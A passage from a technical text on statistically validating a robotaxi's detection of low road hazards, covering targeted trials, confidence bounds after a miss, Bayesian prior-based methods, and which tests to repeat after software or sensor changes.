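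Some missed low hazards probably share a single cause, while others have many separate ones. A ground filter that deletes everything below 20 cm affects bricks, planks and tyres alike, and a few trials can expose it. A network's failures on unfamiliar shapes may have thousands of causes. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining may not fix a problem even after engineers have found it.

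### What targeted trials add

Unlike mileage, targeted trials measure the miss rate directly, including misses that cause no harm. This fits Koopman's argument that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even when nobody is hurt.

Targeted trials provide the main support for the safety case's premise about miss rates, but the team may leave out kinds of object that a large fleet would eventually encounter. Mileage is better for checking whether the results carry over to public roads and whether the remaining misses have tolerable consequences, which the safety case also assumes.

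### What one new miss does to the claim

After release, searching a random sample of the taxis' recordings can add to the evidence. At 100 hazards per million km, finding 300 would take about 3 million km of driving. At 30 km/h, that is 100,000 hours of recordings, so software would have to do most of the searching. Any hazard that both this software and the taxi miss would go uncounted, making the miss rate seem lower than it is.

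One miss in n encounters raises the 95% limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n. If the taxi has 300 clean encounters and misses the next hazard, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. It would then need another 172 clean encounters to support the 1% claim again.

A miss weakens the claim more if the claim relied on confidence from before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start with a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that a vehicle meets its engineering goal. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with this belief and the test results. In their method, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the claim is true, which is not what it means in the rule of three.

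Suppose the manufacturer is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and assumes it cannot be below 1 in 10,000. By this method, 83 encounters without a miss are enough to support the 1% limit. If one encounter is a miss, the taxi needs about 540 encounters in total. The most pessimistic version of the prior belief puts all of the 90% confidence on a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Even one miss would be unlikely at that rate, so the miss greatly weakens that belief.

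Both calculations treat the miss as random, but it could be the first sign of a blind spot. Suppose tracing shows that the ground filter deleted a plank just beyond a crest, and the taxi then misses five planks in ten new trials on similar crests. The old limit no longer applies to encounters on such crests, no matter how many encounters without a miss the wider stratum contains. Encounters on such crests need their own stratum, and the manufacturer should restrict driving on these roads until engineers fix the cause.

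After a fix, the manufacturer should run a new set of trials in the affected stratum and report every attempt, including the failed ones. If the fixes don't work and the true miss rate stays at 1%, each run of 300 encounters has a 5% chance of showing no misses. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one such result is about 40%.

### What to repeat after a change

Test results from an old software version support a new one only to the extent that engineers can show the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which, combined with strong prior confidence, supports the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no extra miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds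 the original 69 million partly because the strong prior confidence applied only to the old version.

Low-hazard trials are much cheaper to repeat than millions of miles, and the kind of change determines which ones the manufacturer needs.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Recorded encounters from every stratum, plus track trials in the weakest ones |
| New ground model or filter threshold | Trials with low objects on level roads, crests, dips and rough surfaces, plus checks for false stops |
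| New tracker or planner settings | Whole encounters, including braking |
| New or repositioned sensor | Physical trials in every stratum, because old recordings lack the new sensor's data |
| New city or season | Trials in conditions that differ, with new estimates of how often each stratum occurs |

After a software change, the team can replay thousands of recorded encounters through the new version without returning to the track. A recording remains valid until the new version would have steered or braked differently, so it can usually show whether the software reports the hazard in time, but not whether the taxi then stops.

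If engineers keep adjusting the software to the same recordings, a clean result becomes weaker evidence with each release. The team should therefore add some new objects and roads for every major release.
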